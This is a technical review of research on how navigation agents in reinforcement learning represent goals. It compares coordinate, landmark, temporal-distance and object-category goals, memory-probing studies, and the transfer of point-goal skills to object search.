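One way around this is to keep the actions the same and change the frame of reference in the input. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained the same network on 13 Atari games with the positions and velocities of objects measured either from a fixed point on the screen or from an important object, usually the player's character. On a scale where 1 is human level, the average score was 0.54 with fixed coordinates and 1.10 with relative ones. In altered versions of the games, scores fell by 30% with fixed coordinates and 4% with relative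 ones. So the frame of reference can matter a great deal even when the actions are identical. But these games mostly reward reacting to visible objects, so the result supports the finding for aiming and provides little evidence about finding an unmarked place.

The room was also small and had no obstacles, which may have made a single kind of action look sufficient. In *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* (Lan, Hunt and Summerfield, 2025), 200 people navigated 8 × 8 grids, some with obstacles. At each step, participants could click on an arrow or on a picture of a neighbouring square's contents. Both kinds of response led to the same squares in the same number of steps, so shorter paths could not explain a preference. People needed the fewest steps when they were free to use both. They used arrows for most of the journey (73.8% of steps in open grids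 and 63.6% in grids with obstacles) and tended to switch to pictures when they were next to landmarks or the goal. Networks trained on an equivalent task mixed the two in nearly the same way. Arrows and pictures don't correspond to allocentric and egocentric actions, but the experiment shows that the best strategy for one task can be a mixture.

### Combining the two kinds of map

In *Composing egocentric and allocentric maps for flexible navigation*, Shani and Dayan (2026) built a mixture into the agent itself. Their agent searches for a reward in a 20 × 20 grid with U-shaped barriers. The barriers and the reward move every 1,000 episodes. The agent receives its coordinates and a view of the squares around it, but no information about where the reward is.

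The agent learns a map from each input. Both are successor representations, which predict how often the agent will visit each state s′ after taking action a in state s:

M(s′ | s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′)]

The term 1(sₜ = s′) is 1 if the agent is in s′ at step t and 0 otherwise, and γ, a number below 1, makes later visits count less. In the allocentric map, a state is a square of the grid. In the egocentric map, it is a view, such as "barrier directly ahead", which can occur in many places. The agent multiplies the predicted visits by learned weights and adds them up. The value of being at position (x, y) and facing direction d is then the sum of two parts:

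V(x, y, d) = V_A(x, y) + V_E(x, y, d)

The allocentric part V_A rose smoothly towards the reward and depended little on the barriers. The egocentric part V_E lowered the value of heading into a barrier. For example, a square near the reward might have an allocentric value of 5, and facing a barrier there might subtract 3, leaving a total of 2. When the world changed, the agent had to learn the reward's new location, but what it had learned about barriers still applied.

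Shani and Dayan compared this agent with one that had only the allocentric map, over 30 sets of five worlds. After each change, the combined agent quickly found efficient paths again. The allocentric agent was much slower, got caught in new barriers and avoided empty squares where old barriers had stood. An agent with only the egocentric map also did poorly, because its local view did not give it enough information to find the reward.

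The comparison somewhat favours the combined agent. Before training, the researchers initialized its egocentric map with random walks in worlds with barriers, but the allocentric map with random walks in an empty grid. They also gave most of the worlds the same local shapes, and the benefit varied with how consistent these shapes were. The benefit shrank when the agent could see further, probably because larger views are less likely to recur in a new world. The successor representation did not overcome this, although it was supposed to do so by linking similar views.

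The 2026 model by Vijayabaskaran and Cheng used the same small room and unmarked spot, but the network received the distance and direction to the goal and the agent's heading as well as the camera image. Either these numbers or the image alone was enough to solve the task, but agents that always had both during training came to depend on both. When tested, they reached the goal in 56% of trials with only the image and 39% with only the numbers, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents that trained without one input or the other for a third of their training could navigate almost perfectly with either alone.

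## Coordinates as the goal

An agent without a camera can learn to navigate using coordinates alone. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained "blind" agents that sensed only their own motion and sent them to given coordinates in buildings they had never entered.

The agent received its goal as coordinates, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start. At every step it also received its exact position and heading relative to the start, and its distance to the goal when it was within half a metre. It could step forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees to either side, or stop. It had no camera, touch sensor or map. Its network was an LSTM, a recurrent network whose memory is a set of numbers carried from each step to the next. The memory held 3,072 numbers and was blank at the start of every episode.

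The agents trained for about two billion steps in scans of 483 real buildings. They received a reward for reducing the shortest walking distance to the goal, a bonus for stopping within 20 centimetres of it, and a small penalty for every step. The test consisted of 1,008 episodes in 18 other buildings, with goals up to 30 metres away and no nearly straight routes.

The blind agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes, with an SPL of 62.9 on a scale of 0 to 100. An earlier agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of buildings, had about the same success rate (94.0%) but an SPL of 83.0, so sight mainly shortened the route.

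Wijmans and colleagues also compared their agents with the Bug algorithm, a hand-written rule that heads straight for the goal and, on meeting a wall, follows it until the way is clear. The difficulty is choosing whether to turn left or right at the wall. Even with an oracle that always picked the better side, the algorithm's SPL was only 46, though it always reached the goal. The blind agents had no oracle, so they must have learned something better than the rule.

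The blind agents followed walls and spent most of each episode close to one, although the reward favoured direct routes. A blind agent can find an obstacle only by bumping into it. It has no collision sensor, but it can infer a collision when it tries to step forward and its position hardly changes. A linear classifier identified from the agent's memory whether the last action had ended in a collision with 98% accuracy, and with 96% accuracy from only ten of the memory's 3,072 values. The network had evidently learned to compare its actions with its movement and store the result compactly, though this doesn't show whether the agent uses that information to steer.

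To find out how far back the agent's memory reached, the researchers rebuilt it at each step from only the most recent observations. With a single observation, the agent almost never succeeded. Its performance improved as the window of observations grew to about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels 89 metres on average. Like other ablations, this test may exaggerate how much the task depends on what was removed. Agents trained with a fixed window did better than this agent did with a window of the same length, but even those trained with 256 steps, the longest window that was practical to train, did not match an agent with unlimited memory.

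### Moving one agent's memory into another

A long memory could record the path or contain something more like a map. Wijmans and colleagues tested which by moving the memory from one agent to another.

The first agent starts with a blank memory in an unfamiliar building and finds its way from a point S to a point T. When it arrives, the researchers copy its 3,072 memory values into a second blind agent as its initial memory. They place this transplant agent at S and give it the same goal. It has the same design and sensors as the first agent, but has trained separately on starting with such memories. Its rewards never affect the first agent, which therefore has no incentive to store anything for a successor.

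The transplant agent's SPL was 85.0, roughly the level of the best agents with cameras, compared with 62.9 for the first agent. The memory must therefore have held more than the first agent's path, because with the path alone the transplant agent could at best have repeated it, detours included.

The fairest estimate of the memory's contribution to this gain is 13 points of SPL, not the full 22. Two control agents were trained in the same way, one with a blank memory and one with the memory of an untrained network that had been moved along the first agent's path. The agent with the real memory beat both by 13 points, so the controls scored about 72, nine points above the first agent. They did better partly because the second run took place only if the first had succeeded. Leaving out the failures alone would raise the first agent's SPL to about 66 (62.9/0.951). The transplant agent also began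 with the heading that the first agent had at the end of its run, which may have given it useful information.

The memory was equally useful for the return journey from T to S, whereas a list of actions would not have been. The transplant agent also left the first agent's path. In episodes where the first agent had been inefficient, the transplant agent was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of that path on the way to T, and 0.55 metres on the way back. For example, it might cut diagonally across a room where the first agent had followed two of the walls. In a further experiment, transplant agents that received only the copied memory and their own last action, with no position readings, could still often complete journeys of up to 5 metres.

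An agent can also benefit from memory in this way without a coordinate goal. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Li and Liu (2025) trained a recurrent agent on sparse reward in small mazes, where it saw only the 3 × 3 squares around it. Each time it reached the goal, they returned it to the start without resetting its memory, and its paths became shorter over successive attempts. When they disturbed the parts of its memory most closely related to its paths, the paths doubled in length and its success rate halved.

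### A map without the detours

Wijmans and colleagues then tried to draw a floor plan from the blind agent's memory. They trained a separate network to predict which spots within 2.5 metres of the agent's path were free to walk on, using only the agent's final memory. They scored each prediction by its overlap with the true plan, which is the area marked free in both divided by the area marked free in either. The average overlap was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for the memory of an untrained network.

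A map with an overlap of a third is rough, and some of the overlap comes from what the decoder learned about buildings. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. But the decoder for the untrained network's memory could learn about corridors too, so the 20-point difference must come from what the agent learned to store.

The memory was also selective. Of 216 hand-labelled episodes, 62% contained at least one detour, where the agent left and returned in a rough loop. The average detour took 101 steps. Another decoder estimated the agent's earlier positions from its current memory. For positions 100 steps back, its average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres when it was given memory from a different episode. Its errors were larger for positions on a detour. The transplant agent's routes fit this finding, since they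 left out many of the detours.

Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent's memory keeps what is relevant to reaching the goal. But the memory might leave out loops in the path whatever the goal is. A stricter test would lead an agent along the same path with two different goals and check whether it remembers different parts of the path.

### One building and fixed coordinates

All these agents received coordinates in an episodic frame. Its origin and axes depend on the agent's starting position and heading, so "5 metres ahead" is a different place in every episode. In a global frame, the origin and axes are fixed to the building, so (7, 2) might always be the same corner of the kitchen.

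In an appendix experiment, Wijmans and colleagues kept the network and training procedure but trained each agent in only one of three buildings, giving it both its goal and its own position in global coordinates. The agents reached every goal in their own building without following walls, taking almost the shortest possible route (an average SPL of 99). They never reached the goal in a new building.

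These agents failed differently from the ones in CoinRun. Their goal input worked, and in familiar buildings they went to whatever goal it specified. But they had learned which way to go from each position to each goal, and those routes are useless in a building with different walls. The agents trained in many buildings had instead learned to find a route. Judged by training scores alone, the agents that had memorized routes would look like much better navigators.

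Both groups had the same goal format, the same sensors and the same kind of network. Coordinates therefore do not lead to one particular strategy. But the experiment changed the number of buildings and the frame together, so it can't establish which of the two caused the agents to memorize. There are two missing combinations:

| | One building | Many buildings |
|---|---|---|
| **Global frame** | Memorized routes, no wall-following | Not tested |
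| **Episodic frame** | Not tested | Wall-following and a rough map |

The change in strategy may require both training in a single building and global coordinates. If the agent trained in many buildings, (7, 2) could be a kitchen in one and solid wall in another. A blind agent would not know which building it was in, so global coordinates would hardly help it. In one building with an episodic frame, the agent would know the floor plan from training but not where on it the episode had started. It might work this out from its first few collisions, which would be a third strategy, different from the two observed.

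### Coordinate goals for agents that can see

The blind agent's memory contains a map, but it is unclear whether every agent with a coordinate goal builds one. Wijmans and colleagues repeated the decoding with an agent that had a depth camera as well as the position readings, and two measures gave conflicting results. By overlap, the map decoded from the trained agent's memory was slightly worse than the one from an untrained network (40.1% against 42.9%). By a measure that gives free and blocked areas equal weight, it was better (61.8% against 53.1%). The researchers could not repeat the transplant, because agents with cameras already take nearly the shortest route and leave a successor little to improve.

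Their conjecture is that strategies such as map-building emerge only when the task has no easier solution. An agent that can see the doorway has less need to remember it. They add that a sighted agent might still store something sparser, such as which places connect to which, and rely on its camera for the rest. Either way, the sensors appear to influence what an agent remembers even when the goal is the same pair of numbers. (The next group of experiments probes point-goal agents with cameras in more detail.)

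The blind agent also had perfect position readings, which no real robot has. *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025) studied a point-goal agent over 262 episodes on a physical robot. The robot had a camera, depth sensors, a motion estimate from its wheels (odometry) and a second position estimate from a laser scanner. Its goal was given as a distance and an angle from the starting point. These numbers stayed the same for the whole episode, so as the agent moved, it had to keep working out where the goal was relative to its current position.

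The robot reached its goal in 92.5% of real episodes, with an SPL of 61.1. An agent with the same set of speed commands, but trained in a simulator without realistic acceleration and braking, succeeded in 10%. Both agents used the same goal format, so simulating acceleration and braking realistically made more difference here than any change of goal format is likely to.

Janny and colleagues disturbed the agent's inputs one kind at a time to see which ones it depended on. Odometry and the depth scan mattered most, and the camera image much less. This makes sense because a coordinate goal doesn't describe what the destination looks like. However, errors in the agent's estimated position become errors in the goal. When the researchers replaced the laser-based position estimate with one derived from camera images, the success rate in their test fell from 100% to 42.9%, which they link to the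 robot's failure to stop at precisely the right spot.

The fixed goal coordinates also caused trouble near the end of the route. By default, the researchers erased the agent's memory once the robot was within 2 metres of the goal. Without this step, the robot's success rate was 40% instead of 100%, partly because it tended to stop too early. Erasing the memory also reset the coordinate frame, so the goal was redefined relative to the robot's current position. The improvement may therefore be due to the new coordinates as much as to the erased memory. Erasing the memory throughout the episode lowered the success rate to 85% when done every 30 seconds and 75% when done every 3 seconds. With frequent erasure, the robot lost track of where it had already been and got stuck. Each success rate comes from at most 20 runs, so the difference between 85% and 75% is about two runs.

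Janny and colleagues could also decode a map from this agent's memory, covering a 3-by-3-metre square around the robot. The map matched the building well, even at doors and glass walls, but had large errors in the sensors' blind zone. This suggests that much of the map came from what the robot was sensing at the time, so it is weaker evidence of a remembered map than the blind agent's map, which could not have come from sight.

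The memory also contained some information about the future. A linear readout of the memory alone could predict the robot's position about six seconds ahead with a mean error of 0.77 metres. When the readout also received the goal and the agent's previous action, the error fell to 0.44 metres. The agent evidently had a short-range plan, but the researchers found no evidence of correct long-range ones. They describe a "tunnel vision" in which the robot pursued routes that a person would quickly have dismissed. One goal was close in a straight line but could only be reached by a long route, and the robot failed to reach it in all three attempts.

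Designers can address this weakness directly in training. *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) describes a navigation model whose training data includes 922,000 examples with coordinate goals. In 348,000 of them, the robot can approach the target in nearly a straight line. Others teach it to avoid nearby obstacles or, in the hardest cases, to search for a path when the direct approach fails. The report also uses point-goal navigation as a controlled baseline, because the goal is simple enough to specify that language can't confound the results.

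### The same street corner in different numbers

A coordinate can be encoded for the network in several ways, and *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues, 2018) compared some of them. The agent moved through parts of New York, London and Paris by jumping between Google Street View panoramas. In each 1,000-step episode, it acted as a courier. When it came within 100 metres of its destination, it received a reward proportional to the length of the trip and then a new destination.

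This agent had almost the opposite information from the blind agent. It saw an 84 × 84 pixel image of the street but never received its own position. The goal was specified in a global frame, so it did not change as the agent moved. To use it, the agent had to recognize from the image where it was and know how that place related to the goal. It could learn this only for a city it had trained in.

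The standard encoding described the goal by its distances to a fixed list of 644 landmarks. If dᵢ is the distance from the goal to landmark i, the network received

gᵢ = exp(−α dᵢ) / Σₖ exp(−α dₖ)

with α = 0.002. Suppose there are only three landmarks, at 100, 600 and 2,000 metres from the goal. The three exponentials are 0.82, 0.30 and 0.02, and dividing by their sum gives 0.72, 0.26 and 0.02. Nearby landmarks dominate the description, and distant ones drop out.

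Mirowski and colleagues also trained agents in Greenwich Village with other encodings of the goal. One agent received the goal's latitude and longitude as two numbers between 0 and 1. Another received them as 100-metre bins, 35 in each direction. The two numbers worked best, and the landmark distances did about as well. Removing seven of every eight landmarks reduced performance only slightly. The researchers kept the landmarks for their other experiments because landmark distances do not depend on how a map's coordinates are scaled.

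A final agent received no goal. It learned to run in circles of increasing radius, which is a sensible way to search when the destination could be in any direction and coming within 100 metres is enough. It earned much less reward than the agents with goals. In this task, having the goal information mattered far more than how it was encoded. The agent's reward also shows how much exploration alone can earn, a baseline that many comparisons lack.

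The agent could also have learned to reach the goal during training without using the goal input. It received some reward before arrival, and its last reward was one of its inputs. Mirowski and colleagues were concerned that if this early reward covered a wider area, the agent would follow the rising rewards to the goal rather than learn to read the goal description. They therefore limited the early reward to within 200 metres of the goal, and started training with nearby goals instead of widening the area.

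These comparisons used goals from the same areas in training and testing. In another experiment, the researchers excluded a quarter of the map, in squares of three sizes, from the training goals and then tested the agent only on goals inside those squares. The agent could still pass through them during training.

| Side of withheld squares | Reward on training goals | Reward on withheld goals | Withheld goals missed |
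|---|---|---|---|
| About 250 m | 655 | 567 | 11% |
| About 500 m | 637 | 293 | 20% |
| About 1 km | 623 | 164 | 38% |

The agent took a similar number of steps to cover the first half of the trip in all three cases, so it could evidently head in roughly the right direction but had trouble with the final approach. Mirowski and colleagues attribute this to the landmark encoding. Some of the large squares contained several landmarks, and the network had rarely or never received high values for those landmarks during training. Latitude and longitude might not have this problem, since the coordinates of a withheld square lie between familiar values, but the researchers tested only landmarks. Two encodings that work equally well for familiar goals could still differ on new ones, just as egocentric and allocentric actions did in the guidance task.

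The researchers designed the network so that one part interpreted the goal and another chose the actions. They hoped the first part would turn the fixed goal into a direction relative to the agent. A decoder could recover this direction from the first part's activity only roughly, with an average error of about 60 degrees, compared with 90 for guessing. The division was still useful because, after training on four areas of Manhattan, the agent could learn a fifth by retraining only the part that interpreted the goal. It then did about as well as an agent trained on all five together. The agent has to learn what global coordinates mean in each new area, but much of its skill at moving through streets carries over.

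### Distances in steps instead of metres

Distances in metres have an obvious weakness as a description of a goal. Two places on either side of a long wall have almost the same distances to every landmark, yet walking from one to the other may take a hundred steps. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, proposed to describe a goal by how long it takes to get there from every other state. For K states, the description is the list

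φ(g) = [d(s₁, g), d(s₂, g), …, d(s_K, g)]

where d(s, g) is the temporal distance, which in a world without chance is the number of steps on the shortest path from s to g.

Park and colleagues prove two properties of this description. First, it contains enough information for the best possible policy. For example, if an agent in a maze is 12 steps from the goal and the entries for the neighbouring squares are 13, 13 and 11, it should move to the square with 11. Second, it leaves out irrelevant detail. Two photographs of one place in different light have the same description, because the light does not affect how long it takes to get there. This proof assumes that every observation can come from only one underlying state.

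Nobody can list the distances from every state in a realistic task, so the practical method learns them. It trains one network to turn a state s into a vector ψ(s) and another to turn a goal g into a vector φ(g), so that the dot product of the two vectors estimates how quickly the agent can get from s to g. A separate learner then receives φ(g) in place of the original goal.

The researchers tested this on OGBench, a benchmark in which agents learn to reach goals from a fixed set of recorded movements. Across 13 tasks with numerical observations, one learning algorithm's average success rate rose from 34% with the original goal to 41% with the new encoding. The improvement came from the five tasks with a robot arm, where the average rose from 30% to 50%. In the eight tasks that involved moving to a place or dribbling a ball there, it went from 37% to 36%. In the two mazes where the agent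 was a simple point and the goal was little more than a pair of coordinates, the original goal did slightly better (78% against 76%, and 52% against 46%).

The new encoding also held up better than the original goals when Park and colleagues added random noise to the goals at test time. But on two puzzles with camera images, agents using the new encoding failed completely, while agents given the original goal image succeeded in 22% and 65% of attempts. This was probably because of the network design. An agent given the original goal image could process it together with the current image from the first layer, but an agent using the new encoding had to process the two separately. When the researchers made the agent process the original goal image separately too, its success rate also fell to zero.

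If the benefit comes from temporal distances, exact distances should help more than learned estimates. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated the exact distances in OGBench's mazes and left the rest of the learner unchanged. Six of nine comparisons showed no clear difference, while the exact distances were better in two and the learned estimates in one.

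They then added noise to the exact distances. In the largest maze they studied with a simulated four-legged robot, they added so much noise to the long distances that faraway goals tended to rank in reverse order. The success rate fell by only 5 to 6 points, which could be chance. Finally, they replaced the whole list with random numbers, fixed for each square of the maze. This code worked as well as the others, even though it identifies the goal square without containing any information about where it is.

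| Goal encoding | Success rate | With extra encoding of the agent's own position |
|---|---|---|
| Original goal | 15.7% | 71.0% |
| Learned distances | 32.2% | 83.9% |
| Exact distances | 30.0% | – |
| Random numbers | 31.9% | – |

Sakib and colleagues conclude that these agents extract little more from the goal than its identity. Encoding the robot's own position helped much more, as the right-hand column shows. The researchers passed the robot's x and y coordinates through a fixed set of sine and cosine functions, so that a small change in position changes many numbers, and added the results to its observations. Even the random code, which did no more than identify the goal, raised the success rate by about 40 points when they used it to describe the robot's position instead.

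This also casts doubt on an earlier experiment by Park and colleagues, in which exact temporal distances greatly improved learning in a puzzle called Lights Out. The agent received these distances for its current state as well as for the goal, so the benefit may have come from the distances for the state.

The encoding of the goal still had some effect. All three codes doubled the success rate achieved with the original goal, and the learned distances added 13 points even when the agent had the better encoding of its own position. The original goal may be hard to use because it mixes the target position with numbers describing the robot's body, whereas any of the codes makes it easy to tell one goal from another. But Sakib and colleagues cannot firmly explain why a more distinctive encoding of position helps so much. This encoding did not help in robot arm tasks or in mazes where the agent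 was a simple point, and they did not test it with camera images.

Their agents also navigated the mazes that their training data came from, like the blind agents trained in a single building. A name for each place can be enough in that setting, because the agent can learn the way to each one separately. But if the names are random numbers, a network can't work out where an unfamiliar goal lies from the goals around it. An agent that had never trained on goals in part of the maze, like the courier with its withheld squares, would need an encoding that gives neighbouring places similar descriptions.

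## Coordinates and object categories in the same rooms

In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) trained near-identical networks in the same simulated rooms, some to reach coordinates and others to find an object of a named category. They then examined what the networks' memories contained. This design removed most of the confounds that usually come with a change of goal format.

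### Eight networks on the same paths

The rooms came from the simulator AI2-THOR. In every agent, an encoder turned the camera image into a list of numbers. A recurrent memory of 512 units combined these numbers with the goal at each step and determined the next action. An object-goal agent received a category, such as "bowl", that stayed the same for the whole episode. A point-goal agent received the current distance and direction to its target at every step.

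Each kind of agent came in two versions. One used ResNet18, an image network pretrained on photographs, and kept its weights fixed. The other used a small five-layer network that was trained on the reward along with the rest of the agent. Each of the four trained agents had an untrained control with random weights in its memory. The controls show how much a probe can read from a network that has learned nothing about navigation.

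A capable agent seldom bumps into things or returns to a place by mistake, so its own paths contain few examples of either. The researchers therefore had a person steer through the rooms, colliding with things and revisiting places on purpose, and led all eight networks along the recorded paths. At every step they saved the values of the 512 units and facts from the simulator. These included the distance to the target, whether the target was in view and within a metre, which nearby spots the agent could walk to, how far the agent was from its starting point, and whether it had been in the same place before.

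For each fact, they trained a probe on 59 paths and tested it on 42 paths in other rooms. The probes were boosted trees, a series of decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. Unlike a linear probe, boosted trees can find information that depends on combinations of units.

### Dividing the credit among units

A probe's accuracy shows that a memory contains some fact, but not which units carry it. To find these units, Dwivedi and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It reveals the units to the probe one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. Since the change depends on which units the probe already has, the method averages over all possible orders. For M units, the value of unit i is

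φᵢ = (1/M!) · Σ_R [f(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − f(Pᵢ)]

where the sum runs over all M! orders R, Pᵢ is the set of units revealed before i in that order, and f is the probe's expected prediction given the units revealed so far.

Suppose a memory has three units, A, B and C, and the probe estimates the probability that the target is visible. Without any units it predicts 0.2, the average over all steps. With A alone it predicts 0.6, with B alone 0.5, and with both 0.8. Adding C never changes the prediction. The units can be added in six orders. In three of them A comes before B and adds 0.4, and in the other three it comes after B and adds 0.3, so its Shapley value is 0.35. B adds 0.3 when it comes before A and 0.2 when it comes after, so its value is 0.25. C gets 0. The three values add up to 0.6, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.8, and A and B share the credit for the information they have in common.

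These values apply to a single step, so the researchers ranked the units by averaging the absolute values over all test steps. In the object-goal agent with ResNet, unit 10 was among the units that mattered most for predicting visibility, and its value was high when the target was visible. Unit 402 was high when something blocked the way ahead.

### What the memories contained

| Information | Object-goal agent with ResNet | Point-goal agents |
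|---|---|---|
| Distance and direction to the target | More than in the controls | Yes, but also in the controls |
| Which nearby spots are free | Mainly those ahead | In all directions, but also in the controls |
| Whether it has been here before | More than in the controls | No |
| Distance from the start | Hardly more than in the controls | Yes, and not in the controls |

The object-goal agent's memory also contained information on whether the target was visible. The probe's prediction of whether the spot directly ahead was free had a correlation of 0.45 with the truth. Given one free spot and one blocked spot, the probe would rate the free one higher about 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. As training progressed, visibility, free spots and earlier visits became much easier to read from this agent's memory than the other facts, which suggests that these three are useful for finding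 objects.

It makes sense that an agent looking for a bowl would remember where it has already looked, while an agent that knows the bowl's coordinates has less need to. But an agent given coordinates can still form such a memory, since the blind agent's memory contained a rough map of where it had been.

Dwivedi and colleagues tested how much the point-goal agents relied on each sensor by disabling one at a time. When random noise replaced the coordinates, the agents' memory contained more information about the spots ahead than about those behind, as in the object-goal agent. When a black image replaced the camera view, the memory contained more about the spots behind. The researchers' explanation is that when the distance to the target changes, the agent must have just moved, so the spot behind it must be free.

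### Removing the target units

To remove a unit, the researchers fixed it at its average value. In the object-goal agent, removing the 10 units most relevant to the target's visibility lowered SPL far more than removing 50 random units. The agent still found many targets but took longer. Removing more of these units also lowered its success rate. Removing the units for free spots lowered SPL less and raised the success rate, possibly because the agent explored more.

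Removing 50 random units or 50 units for free spots barely affected the point-goal agent's performance. But removing the 50 units most relevant to the distance from the start brought its success rate close to zero. Six of these units were also among the most relevant to the distance to the target, and removing only those six had a drastic effect.

Dwivedi and colleagues conclude that information about the target is in about 50 of the 512 units in object-goal agents and in 5 in point-goal agents. Fifty was also the largest number of units they removed in these tests, so the figure may reflect the limit of the tests rather than the actual number of units. The point-goal agent also depended heavily on units whose function nobody had identified. In another test, they removed half of the units that were irrelevant to every fact the probes could read, and the point-goal agent's SPL fell from 71.4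 to 31.4, while the object-goal agent's fell from 22.7 to 20.4.

### How much of the difference is due to the goal format

The point-goal agent with ResNet reached its target in 92.5% of episodes, and the object-goal agent with ResNet in only 45.8%. A network that has mastered its task may store different things from one that still fails about half the time. This is a serious problem because memory contents also differed between object-goal agents with different success rates. The one with the small image network succeeded in 12.4% of episodes, and its memory contained much less about free spots and earlier visits than the ResNet version's. Changing the image network therefore changed the memory's contents about as visibly as changing the goal format did. A fairer comparison would use a point-goal agent from early in training, when it also succeeded about 46% of the time.

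The untrained controls weaken the comparison further. A probe could predict the free spots even from point-goal networks that had never been trained, so finding this information in a trained network is not evidence of what the agent learned. For the version with ResNet, training did not improve the prediction even when the camera was the only working sensor, because the pretrained image network already provided enough information.

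The distance from the start looks more like something the point-goal agents learned, because the probe could not read it from the controls. Dwivedi and colleagues describe it as a sign that the agent tracks its progress. However, the unit most relevant to this distance was nearly constant throughout every episode, so it can't have tracked anything by itself. They suspect that the probe combined such constant units with units for the distance to the target. If an agent starts 5 metres from its target and is now 2 metres away, it has probably moved about 3 metres, and a probe can compute that from the coordinate input even if the agent never does.

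The contrast between 50 units and 5 may reflect the encoder as well as the goal format, because the researchers ran the object-goal ablations on the agent with ResNet and the point-goal ablations on the agent with the small image network. The amount of processing that each goal needs could also explain the contrast. The point-goal agent receives a distance and a direction as two numbers it can use directly, whereas the object-goal agent has to recognize an object, such as a bowl, that can look different in every room.

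The ablations show that each agent depended on information about its target, since removing a few units that carried this information did more damage than removing many random ones. This is a modest finding, because any agent with a working goal input should depend on it. The memory of earlier visits is a more interesting difference in strategy. However, Dwivedi and colleagues did not remove the units that carried this memory, so it is unclear whether the object-goal agent used it to avoid searching the same place twice.

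### A point-goal agent as part of an object search

In *DD-PPO*, Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) trained a point-goal agent with a depth camera for 2.5 billion steps. It reached its goal in 99.7% of episodes in new buildings, with an SPL of 96.9. When researchers trained the same kind of network to find objects, it succeeded in 6.2% of episodes in a public competition. In *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*, Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021) attribute the difference to the need to explore for objects and to the position sensor, which gives a compact measure of progress only when the goal is a coordinate.

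Some of what a point-goal agent learns is still useful without coordinates. *DD-PPO* retrained one on two new tasks: getting as far as possible from the start and visiting as many places as possible. Its network still had an input for coordinates, but this now received an arbitrary vector, which the agent quickly learned to ignore. The agent learned both tasks much faster than a network trained from scratch.

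In *MOPA*, Raychaudhuri, Campari and colleagues used a trained point-goal agent to look for objects without retraining it. Their system detects objects in the camera image and marks them on a map. If the target is on the map, the system sends its coordinates to the point-goal agent. Otherwise it sends the coordinates of a random point nearby, and picks another if the agent hasn't arrived after 50 steps.

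They tested the system on finding three objects in a given order, with the objects placed at random so that knowing their usual locations didn't help. When the simulator supplied perfect object labels, the system found all three in 81% of episodes. With a conventional path planner in place of the point-goal agent, it succeeded in 76% if the planner had the true floor plan, but only 18% or 21% if the planner had to build its own. Choosing points to explore at random also worked better than three more elaborate methods, which reached 72% to 76%.

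The skill of moving through a building therefore carries over from point goals to object goals. But the point-goal agent never had to handle a new goal format, because the rest of the system converted every object category into coordinates. That conversion was the hard part. On a standard object-goal benchmark, the system succeeded in 64% of episodes with perfect object labels and 30% with a real object detector.

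### Learning how to search

An agent trained directly on object goals has to learn to search as well as to move. Ye and colleagues encouraged this with an extra reward for exploring. They divided the building into cubes 2.5 metres wide and rewarded the agent at each step t with

r = 0.25 · 0.995ᵗ / v

where v is the number of steps it has already spent in its current cube. At step 200, for example, the first step in a new cube earns about 0.09 and the fourth earns about 0.02. Together with extra prediction tasks and better visual inputs, this raised the success rate in the competition from 6.2% to 24.5%.

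The agents often wandered around near the target before stopping, because exploring still earned them reward. They also relied heavily on an input that measured how much of the image the target category filled. Without it, one agent's success rate on a separate set of buildings fell from 34.4% to 20.3%.

Agents can also learn to search by imitation, provided the demonstrations include searching. Ramrakhya, Undersander and colleagues (2022), in *Habitat-Web*, paid people online to steer a virtual robot to objects in unfamiliar buildings, and collected 80,000 recordings. An agent trained on 35,000 of them succeeded in 31.6% of episodes. An agent with the same network, trained on a similar number of steps along the shortest paths to the objects, succeeded in 4.4%. The program that generated these paths knew where each object was, so it was in effect demonstrating point-goal navigation to an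 agent that was given only the object's category.

The researchers then compared how each agent searched in 300 episodes. The table includes Ye and colleagues' agent, which had learned from reward. A "peek" is when the agent entered a room and went back after about ten steps.

| Agent | Success rate | Episodes in which it saw at least 75% of the building | Episodes with a peek | Episodes with a look around on the spot |
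|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest paths | 4.4% | 10.1% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Trained on reward | 34.6% | 49.0% | 9.7% | 0% |
| Trained on human recordings | 35.4% | 55.3% | 19.6% | 4.3% |
| People | 93.7% | 52.1% | 13.8% | 5.1% |

All three agents received a category as their goal, but their training data influenced how they searched. The two better agents had almost the same success rate, but only the one trained on human recordings stopped to look around, as people do. It also peeked into rooms about twice as often as the agent trained on reward, though the margins of error for those two figures just touch.

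People succeeded far more often than the agent that imitated them, even though they saw no more of the building, so the extent of the search can't explain the gap.

### Recognizing the target and stopping

More recent work suggests that recognition explains much of it. In *StopWatch*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied an agent built on a pretrained vision-language model, which imitated a program that explores buildings systematically. When asked to find categories that had never been goals in training, the agent came within 25 centimetres of the target in 76% of episodes but succeeded in only 52%. In the rest, it usually walked past without stopping.

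When the agent received a line of text before every action, listing the objects in view and the distance to the target, its success rate rose to 89%. This text gives the agent some of the information that coordinates provide, because a point-goal agent's sensor also measures the distance to the target. So a large part of the difficulty of object goals is that the agent has to work out such information for itself.

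Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to how imitation works. Until the target comes into view, the demonstrator explores the same way whatever it is looking for, so the agent can copy this behaviour for any category. But each demonstration contains only one "stop" action, at the very end and always at an object from a training category, so the agent gets very little practice connecting the goal's name with what it sees.

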